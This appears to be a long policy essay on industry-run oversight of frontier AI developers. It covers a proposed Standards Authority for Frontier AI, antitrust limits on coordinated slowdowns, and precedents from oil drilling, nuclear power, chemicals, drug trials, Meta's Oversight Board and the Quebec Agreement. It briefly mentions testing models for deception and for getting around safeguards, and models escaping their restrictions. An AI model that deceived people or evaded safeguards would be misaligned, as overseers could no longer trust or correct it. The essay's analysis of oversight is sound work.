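The body would choose benchmarks, and any developer whose model exceeded certain thresholds on them would count as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it let people download the model. Other developers would be exempt. The tests would cover dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. The body would at first design them with the developers, then write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

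Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. This would go far beyond anything the Frontier Model Forum does. He didn't explain who would order the slowdown or what would happen to a developer that refused.

Hassabis' essay was popular with his rivals. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year and described his talks with the administration as very positive. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the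 White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The government's plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a draft executive order that failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

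The three companies had been discussing a standards body even before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September The Information reported that they now meant to set one up without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises its planned work:

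- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- setting guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining what developers' voluntary safety promises require in practice
- deciding what qualifications independent auditors need

None of these tasks would let SAFA stop a release. The working group also disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources to test them thoroughly.

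SAFA's power to qualify auditors may be its most important. An auditor who needs SAFA's approval to work has a reason not to offend the companies behind it. But common qualifications could stop a developer from hiring the least demanding auditor it can find.

### Who would run it, and how much is confirmed

The working group's candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Its shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an investor. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Christiano's appointment would raise questions about conflicts of interest, because he already advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a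 release.

These people are only candidates. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan, but according to 李, nobody had yet formally contacted some of the others.

OpenAI confirmed publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. The Information's unnamed sources supplied the name, launch date, candidates and list of tasks, and reported the decision to go ahead without the government. Stan says her publication had not independently verified these details. Later articles mostly repeat The Information's report, so they add little to its credibility.

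None of the three companies appears to have announced SAFA's launch, charter or chief executive by early December 2026, although they said a great deal about safety. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House accord the companies signed in September included a promise to meet regularly and establish safety standards. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. According to Ya Libnan, the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

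On 4 December the companies' executives joined King Charles III in London to launch the Dumfries House Principles. Under the principles, developers should accept a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm, but the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August, attended as Google DeepMind's chair. SAFA may still be on schedule, since the companies' target extended into 2027.

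### Why brokers obey FINRA

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and is funded by its members' fees. It is a self-regulatory body, through which an industry sets rules for its own members and may punish them, but much of its power comes from the government.

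American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm loses the right to do that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties on appeal. An AI body based only on an agreement between companies would lack most of this legal authority and oversight.

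| | FINRA | An AI body without a law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers who deal with the public | Each developer chooses |
| Access to evidence | Members must hand over records | Whatever each developer agrees to show |
| Fines | Members must pay or risk losing their business | Only those a developer accepted by contract |
| Expulsion | Ends the firm's business with the public | Hurts the developer's reputation, but it can go on selling |
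| Government oversight | The SEC supervises it | None |

Voluntary membership weakens every other power. In the earlier invented example, a developer with a 50% chance of being caught would obey a veto only if the penalty exceeded $500 million. A voluntary body could put such a fine in its contract, but few developers would sign, and any that did could leave before their next dangerous release. Members could make the threat more believable by depositing the money in advance, but there is no report that SAFA's founders plan this.

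Access to models would be just as uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that outside evaluators currently see models at each company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who criticises one model may be denied access to the next one.

FINRA also limits its members' control by requiring that governors who represent the public outnumber those from the industry. Hassabis's independent experts might serve the same purpose, but the reports about SAFA don't specify how it would divide its seats. Even a majority of outsiders can become friendlier to the industry as their own interests change. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded AI testing with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. It wants the writing of safety standards funded entirely from outside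 the industry, but would let developers pay for shared testing equipment.

FINRA is only a partial precedent for a joint oversight board, even if a law backs the board. Foreign spies would have a strong reason to target a body with early access to every leading AI model, whereas a broker's accounts are rarely useful for attacking a country. Tests of AI models are also less settled than the accounting rules that financial inspectors apply.

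### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Competition law is another difficulty, because American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", examining how the agreement affects competition in practice.

Suppose three developers discover that their newest models can help people attack power stations. They could share the evidence and each decide independently to delay release. If they instead agreed to release nothing for three months, customers would lose competition between better products during that time. An antitrust lawyer might compare this to an agreement to limit output, even if every executive sincerely feared an attack.

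A joint pause in AI development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices led to unsafe work. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing a safety benefit against a loss of competition. No court appears to have ruled on a joint pause, so the legal risk is hard to estimate.

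The uncertainty may discourage cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes worries inside the leading developers that working together would attract scrutiny from regulators in several countries, and says that Anthropic had asked for official guidance. A contributor to Lawfare calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

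Companies could reduce the danger by giving their test results to an independent organisation, which would publish its conclusions without sharing any company's plans or prices. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly advises companies to define the cooperation narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information and keep making decisions independently. This approach would probably suit most of SAFA's planned work. But if each developer still decides independently, its competitors can't veto its decisions, and a developer that waits can't be sure the others will too.

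The government could offer more certainty. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the FTC, said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. As Mondaq points out, that statement doesn't settle whether developers may agree on research pace or release dates. Another Lawfare article suggests new guidance under which good-faith safety research would be judged by the rule of reason. A company can also describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would challenge it, though a favourable answer doesn't stop a customer or competitor from suing.

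Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for work on safety standards. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Officials from both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way for established companies to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice under President Biden, argued that the law already allows legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who leads it now, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026)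 calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives and that the government should regulate them directly.

Kanter's argument works well for shared tests and incident reports, but less well for a promise to stop training. If the law forbids that promise, developers need an exemption or a government order to make it binding. If the law allows it, officials could say so clearly with little harm to the public. An exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only pauses that a public agency had approved and could end.

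Government supervision has given finance some protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that investors couldn't use antitrust law to challenge commission rates that the New York Stock Exchange had fixed, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. If SAFA's founders went ahead without the government, they would lose both the power to enforce a joint slowdown and a possible antitrust defence for it.

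### If a large developer stays out

According to 李, SAFA's first assessments will probably not cover Meta or many makers of open models, which anyone can download. These developers might come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. But Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination, and a voluntary body couldn't make him submit a model.

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster depends on which company stays outside the joint body. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 (the lead divided by the enmity), giving a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader joins and a delay lets an outside rival halve the gap, the chance rises to 80%. If the leader stays out and its lead grows to 0.3 because its rivals slow down, the chance falls to 40%.

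This result is too favorable to a leader that stays out. The model assumes that such a leader would use a larger lead for safety work, but a real company might use the time to get further ahead, and the body's members couldn't check which it was doing. The calculation is more convincing about the runner-up, since a leader has good reason to refuse a long delay if its closest competitor hasn't joined.

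Large companies stay out of such agreements. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with six governments. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta hadn't signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Google's absence is awkward for SAFA because Google is one of its three founders. Google may, however, have objected to the wording or needed more time.

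Members have few ways to put pressure on an outsider. They could refuse to do business with it, but a joint boycott might break antitrust law. Large customers could insist on certified models, which would give developers a reason to join even if no law required it. Hassabis also hopes that developers will value the prestige of being a recognised Frontier Lab, but a company trying to catch up may care more about speed.

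Hassabis's plan to make the assessment compulsory for sales in the United States would cover Meta and any foreign developer that wanted American customers. But it would require government action, and a developer could still train a model abroad or use it privately without review.

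## What do other industries show about shared oversight?

The AI bodies are young and disclose little. Companies in oil, nuclear power, chemicals, medicine and social media have shared control or accepted outside checks for longer, and their arrangements are better documented, partly because accidents made the details public.

### Minority partners at the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Explosions killed 11 of the 126 people aboard the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and 3.19 million barrels of oil spilled into the sea, according to *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

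BP owned 65% of the Macondo well and, as its operator, ran the drilling. Anadarko, an American oil company, owned 25%, and MOEX, part of the Japanese group Mitsui, owned 10%. Macondo is the closest match to a leading AI developer with minority partners, because one company made the daily decisions while the others shared the costs and any profits.

Under BP, Anadarko and MOEX's *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement* (2009), BP had the exclusive right to run operations, and its partners could direct it only through votes. Their main rights were these:

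- **Information:** BP had to send them a drilling report every working day, along with test results. They could also get live data if they had access to BP's system and paid the extra cost.
- **Inspection:** They could visit the rig, normally with 48 hours' notice, if they didn't unreasonably interfere with the work.
- **Spending:** BP generally needed approval for any operation costing $500,000 or more, and fresh approval if a well ran more than 10% over budget.
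- **Removal:** They could vote BP out if a court found it grossly negligent, or if it committed a serious breach and didn't correct it within 30 days. The change took at least 90 days.

Once drilling had begun, the partners' right over spending was closer to a right to leave than to a veto. Companies holding as little as 10% of the well could approve an overrun, so BP could approve one alone. A partner that refused to pay its share would lose some or all of its claim to the oil, and BP could continue by covering that share. Anadarko's share of the drilling costs came to $38.5 million, which gave it a strong reason to keep paying.

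The agreement also let BP refuse any operation it reasonably believed to be unsafe, but that clause gave the partners no matching right to stop BP.

The partners could see a lot of information. BP's *Daily Operations Report* (2010), prepared for them early on 19 April, recorded that the crew had fitted six centralizers, devices that keep a steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can fill the space around it evenly. BP's cement contractor had recommended 21. Investigators never established how much the missing centralizers mattered, but the report shows that a partner may learn little from a figure alone, since an engineer at Anadarko could have read that six were fitted without learning that anyone had asked for more.

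The crew made the decisive mistake on the day of the explosion, when they lowered the pressure in the well to test whether the cement would hold and misread the result. The partners would not have received the daily report on that test until the next morning. In Petroleum News' *Possible Anadarko liability for some spill costs causes concern*, an Anadarko spokesman said that his company had nobody on the rig and that BP hadn't consulted it about decisions there. The court later ruled that Anadarko had no duty to intervene, whatever information it could see.

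The partners still had to pay. BP initially billed Anadarko for $272.2 million and Mitsui for $111 million. Both resisted, and Watkins (2010) explains that their contracts limited what they owed if BP had been grossly negligent. In 2011 MOEX settled with BP for $1.065 billion and Anadarko for $4 billion. In return, BP agreed to cover certain later claims against Anadarko, but not fines. MOEX paid $70 million in civil penalties and promised at least $20 million of environmental projects. The court found Anadarko not to blame but fined it $159.5 million as a part-owner of the well, according to the Associated Press' *Gulf Oil Spill*.

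The court also estimated that the cost-saving decisions that contributed to the blowout had saved $13.5 million, of which BP's share was about $8.8 million and Anadarko's about $3.4 million. Anadarko lost over $4.1 billion, so the skipped precautions would have been worth the money to it if they had cut the chance of a blowout by a twelfth of a percentage point. BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion in civil penalties for water pollution alone, so it would have gained from the precautions if they had cut the chance by a sixth of a point.

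In the invented example of a $500 million AI release, the developer takes a risk because it profits from doing so. BP's people, by contrast, took risks that were bad for BP, and partners who would also have preferred caution had neither the knowledge nor the authority to correct them in time. Giving partners a share of the losses therefore does little good if they find out about a danger only when they are asked to pay.

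The comparison is weaker on liability. Anadarko paid a fine because the law holds the owners of a leaking well responsible. An investor in an AI company owns shares in the company, not the model, so it wouldn't normally face such a fine. Anadarko argued that a heavy fine would push minority partners to seek a larger role in drilling, which would complicate safety decisions. The judge replied that partners might instead learn to avoid careless operators, according to gCaptain's *Anadarko Ordered to Pay $159.5 Million for Deepwater Horizon Spill*. Jim Noe, who represented smaller oil companies, expected the same, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deepwater a warning for junior partners*. The risk of losing partners would put pressure on an operator that needs them, but less on an AI developer that can easily replace its investors.

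### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against the whole industry. INPO's Jeff Place still makes this argument in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

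The companies that run U.S. nuclear plants control the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but they also gave it the authority to put pressure on any one of them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, calls this self-regulation through peer review and counts 27 INPO members. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to watch a plant at work, then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

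INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. Poor ratings also cost money, because the companies jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. If a company still won't improve, the NRC can close the plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

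The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly this could work. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and described the problems as longstanding, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC brought no charge. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC shut it down after learning that operators regularly slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's leaders soon left. The plant didn't restart until 1989.

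INPO's inspectors did their job well, identifying the trouble 27 months before the shutdown, but their private criticism didn't make the owner fix the plant. INPO's letter had more influence once the reactors were idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The NRC had seen a sleeping operator but missed what INPO already understood about the management.

Rees considered INPO highly successful. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The two bodies work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

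Like nuclear companies, AI developers are few and share a reputation that they could lose. The two industries differ most in how their companies compete. Most of the companies that founded INPO sold electricity to customers who couldn't go elsewhere, so a company didn't lose customers to a rival when it closed a plant for repairs, and its engineers could share their best ideas with little risk to its business. An AI developer that teaches a rival how to run safer tests may also help that rival release its models sooner.

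Secrecy is another drawback of the arrangement. Operators speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO's voluntarily submitted reports confidential. But people who live near a badly rated plant then have to trust that somebody will act on the rating. INPO also has trouble reaching newcomers. Place says it has had little communication with some makers of new reactors, especially very small ones, although an accident at one of their reactors would damage the rest of the industry.

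### A chemical industry programme without penalties

Chemical companies faced a similar problem in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

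The codes required companies to run safety and pollution programmes but let each one set its own targets. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short of the codes.

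King and Lenox tested whether this worked in four steps.

1. They collected the reports of toxic emissions that federal law required from manufacturing plants between 1987 and 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.
2. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.
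3. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of workers would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level.
4. They combined the plants' scores into a score for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members started out dirtier than other companies in the same branches and then improved more slowly, though the second result is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership didn't speed up improvement than that it did harm.

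The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by turning public attention to the companies outside it, an effect its founders did not intend.

Some of this may be because members reported their emissions more honestly or had already made the easy cuts. The emissions data also don't measure whether members prepared better for accidents. But when economists later accounted for which companies chose to join, they still found no average reduction in air pollution from membership.

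Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why such programmes struggle. When one company misbehaves, the whole industry suffers much of the harm, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Companies with bad records also have the most to gain from the respectability that membership gives. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had identified such problems in Responsible Care and argued for regulating the industry differently.

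An industry spokesman replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. He also noted that a United Nations summit had praised Responsible Care. The praise is no answer to the statistics, but the outside checks were a real change, and by adding them the industry partly accepted the criticism. Lenox told the same newspaper that public pressure and more efficient production had done most to clean up the industry.

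A standards body that AI developers run for themselves could easily repeat this history, because the least careful developer would have the strongest reason to want its certificate. Outsiders would also find the problem harder to notice. King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' claims only because the law made thousands of plants publish comparable figures every year, whereas nobody publishes a comparable yearly count of how often each AI developer's models escape their restrictions.

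### Committees that can see whether a drug is killing people

A company testing a new medicine has a conflict of interest much like an AI developer's, because it has spent years on the product and wants it to succeed. In large trials, a data monitoring committee therefore watches the results. The committee usually consists of a few doctors and at least one statistician, none of whom works for the company.

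Patients, doctors and the company normally don't know who is getting the drug and who a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an older medicine. A separate statistician knows, and regularly shows the committee how many people in each group have died or fallen ill. The committee can therefore see a danger that the company can't, and it advises the company whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

The committee and the company agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial, because anyone who keeps checking the results will eventually see an alarming or exciting pattern that is due to luck. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the committee will stop the trial if it sees a difference that would arise by chance only 5% of the time. The committee has a 5% chance of stopping the trial by mistake if it checks once, but about a 14% chance if it checks five times as the results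 build up.

One common solution is to demand far stronger evidence early on. With five equally spaced checks, a method called the O'Brien–Fleming rule stops the trial only for differences this unlikely to arise by chance:

| Check | Highest probability of a chance result |
|---|---|
| First | 0.0005% |
| Second | 0.13% |
| Third | 0.85% |
| Fourth | 2.3% |
| Fifth | 4.1% |

The overall chance of a false alarm is then 5%. Committee members use the rules as a guide to their own judgement, and they often accept weaker evidence when a drug seems to be doing harm, since it would be wrong to let more patients die just to be certain.

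In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million, in some 15,000 patients. That December, a committee monitoring the trial found that 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had been harmless, a gap that large would have appeared by chance in fewer than one in 100 trials. Pfizer's chief executive had praised torcetrapib to investors that same week, but the company stopped the trial within a day of receiving the committee's advice and abandoned the drug.

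The history of AI boards has no case like this. Pfizer was ahead of its rivals with this type of drug and clearly meant to continue. It stopped because outsiders showed it evidence it hadn't seen, while Merck and Roche kept developing similar drugs.

A committee can also correct a company in public. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee knew of more recent results, and it warned the company and the government institute helping to run the trial that the figure might be out of date. The institute published the warning within a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. The Deployment Safety Board is not known to have corrected either of its companies in this way.

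No one has a good count of how often companies follow their committees' advice, because committees work in confidence and the public mostly hears about trials that stopped or disputes that leaked. The advice isn't formally binding, but a company that ignored a warning about deaths would have to explain itself to the agency that decides whether it may sell the drug, and later perhaps to a jury. Its doctors might also refuse to keep treating patients in the trial.

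The committee has much less influence when a company wants to stop a trial. In the CONVINCE trial of a blood pressure drug, the company funding it ended the trial two years early for commercial reasons, so more than 16,000 people had taken part in a study that couldn't properly answer its question. Similarly, an AI board might persuade a developer to delay a model but be unable to make the developer finish the safety research planned for the delay.

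Agreeing on the stopping rule first would transfer most easily to AI. OpenAI's safety committee had no such standard for judging Astra's safeguards. The measurements would transfer less well, because a drug trial has a comparison group and an outcome that everybody can count. No one can release a model to half the world and compare the number of catastrophes, and a test may find no dangerous behaviour only because it used the wrong questions. The committee also knows who the patients are, and they have agreed to take part, unlike the people an AI model might hurt.

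### Meta's board for difficult posts

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review decisions about what people may post on its social networks. The company put $130 million into a trust to fund the Board and added $150 million in 2022. Because the money is in a trust, Meta cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the Board's budget that year. But Meta is still the only contributor, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, which was written by a founding member of the Board. When the money runs low, the Board therefore depends on Meta choosing to give more.

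Meta chose many of the first members, including that author. The Board now recruits its own and has 21.

If Meta's Oversight Board rules that a particular post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. In one case, Meta had removed a video by the Taiwanese authorities that warned people about scams, and the Board overturned the decision. But the Board can only recommend changes to a policy that affects millions of posts.

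Yoshino and Lemos say that by July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a respectable share, but it comes from the Board's own count and includes partly adopted recommendations as successes. It also counts a clearer explanation of a rule the same as a costly change to the service. The binding decisions are few compared with the billions of items people post on Meta's networks each day.

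The Board has also had trouble getting information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The Board had asked about the programme, but learned its size from documents that a former employee leaked to the press. When Meta cut back its moderation in January 2025, the Board criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure, but couldn't reverse the decision.

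Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless think that AI companies could learn from the Board's structure. They recommend funding that the company can't take back and members with fixed, staggered terms whom it can remove only for good cause. They also want published reasons for every decision, and standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. They criticize Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on the same grounds, because its trustees serve one-year terms and its governing agreement wasn't public when they wrote.

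This is good advice about independence, and it comes from people who have had to defend their own. But the Board's independence has rarely been tested by a decision that would cost Meta a lot of money. Restoring a video costs the company almost nothing, while delaying a leading AI model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Board also acts mainly after the event, when a company can still restore a deleted post but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The founding member writing in Just Security accepts this point and wants any AI board to have the mandate and resources to anticipate harm.

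### What the successful bodies had in common

Formal power is a poor guide to which of these bodies changed a company's behaviour.

| Body | Formal power | Where its evidence came from | What a company risked by ignoring it | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo partners | Votes on spending | BP's reports | Very little | No known restraint on BP |
| INPO | Inspections and ratings | Its own teams | Embarrassment, higher premiums, action by the NRC | Found Peach Bottom's problems early, but couldn't fix them alone |
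| Responsible Care | Expulsion | Members' self-assessments | Very little in practice | No sign of faster improvement |
| Data monitoring committees | Advice | Results the company hadn't seen | Refusal of approval, lawsuits | Ended the torcetrapib trial |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Meta, users and outside groups | Bad publicity | Reversed decisions on posts and influenced some policies |

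The committee that stopped torcetrapib could only give advice, while Meta's Oversight Board can issue orders, but only on matters where Meta gives up little by complying. The committee succeeded because it had seen the data on deaths, which Pfizer had not, and because no regulator was likely to approve a drug with that record. INPO in nuclear power and FINRA in finance also gather their own evidence and have a regulator behind them. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant improved only after its regulator, the NRC, used its power.

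The other bodies lacked at least one of these advantages. Macondo's partners received plenty of data, but it came from BP, and they couldn't have stopped the work even if they had spotted the danger. Responsible Care relied on its members' self-reports and didn't punish the worst members.

Five cases can't prove a rule, especially as nuclear power and medicine had strict regulators long before they had these bodies. The regulators may have been responsible for most of the results. The Peach Bottom case suggests otherwise, because INPO recognized that the company was badly managed when the NRC's inspector had seen a man asleep. But a company that ignores INPO or a monitoring committee may lose its permission to run a reactor or sell a drug. An American AI developer doesn't normally need permission to release a model, so a committee that copied either body could inspect the developer but would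 lack the threat that made companies in those industries listen.

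## Can allied governments restrain the one that leads?

A government can make a threat that company boards can't, as the American shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. But only Washington holds that power over American developers, and its allies have no vote on how it uses it. If Washington wanted a dangerous model for its army, or thought the risk worth taking, people in London and Seoul would share the danger with no formal way to object. Britain once had a formal right to object under the 1943 Quebec Agreement, which required its consent before the United States used an atomic bomb against another country.

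### The British veto over the atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in planning an atomic bomb. In July a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. In October President Franklin Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill didn't answer until December, and the programmes stayed separate. By 1943 Britain had less to offer than it had in 1941. The American project was far larger, and Britain couldn't afford to build the factories during the war. The American project's managers were also restricting what they told the British.

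Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent", which gave each country a veto over such use. Britain also agreed to let the American president decide its share of any industrial benefits after the war, because the United States was paying for most of the factories.

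A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian ran the partnership from Washington. It agreed on the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. The agreement set no voting rule for the committee and left it under the governments' control. Scientists in both countries could exchange research freely, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants needed separate arrangements approved by the committee.

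Britain used its right of consent on 4 July 1945, at a meeting of the committee in the Pentagon. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member, said his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. He added that Churchill might want to discuss it with the president in Berlin. Churchill had approved the decision, apparently without putting it to his full Cabinet. The first test of a bomb came twelve days after the meeting, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

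At the same meeting, the committee decided that all the uranium the two countries were buying jointly would go to the United States until the war ended. Its British members later wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* that this would leave Britain without a reserve.

Britain's veto did not restrain the United States in 1945, because Britain was also at war with Japan and wanted the same thing. Japanese civilians had the most to lose, and neither government represented them. We cannot know whether Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, would have obeyed a British refusal. The bombs and aircraft were American, so Britain could not have physically stopped him.

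### How Britain lost it

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war, but Roosevelt died the following April and American officials couldn't find their copy of the document. Roosevelt's private promises did not restrain Congress, because most members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred officials from sharing secret atomic data with any foreign country.

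For more than a year after that, Britain held a veto over American use of the bomb but could learn almost nothing new about the weapon. In 1947 leading senators were furious to learn that a foreign government could in principle forbid the United States to use it. They wanted the veto gone before they approved the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, and Britain badly needed the money. American officials also wanted more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the two countries were dividing. On 7 January 1948, Britain gave up the veto and let the United States have the Congo's output for two years. In return it received information on a limited list of subjects, but little of that information would help it build a bomb.

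This is close to the sale of a vote in the invented example of an AI release, except that the buyer, the United States, could also threaten Britain with the loss of something it needed far more than its vote. The United States could by then do without the partnership much more easily than Britain could. Once the American factories were running, the United States still needed uranium from the partnership but hardly needed British science.

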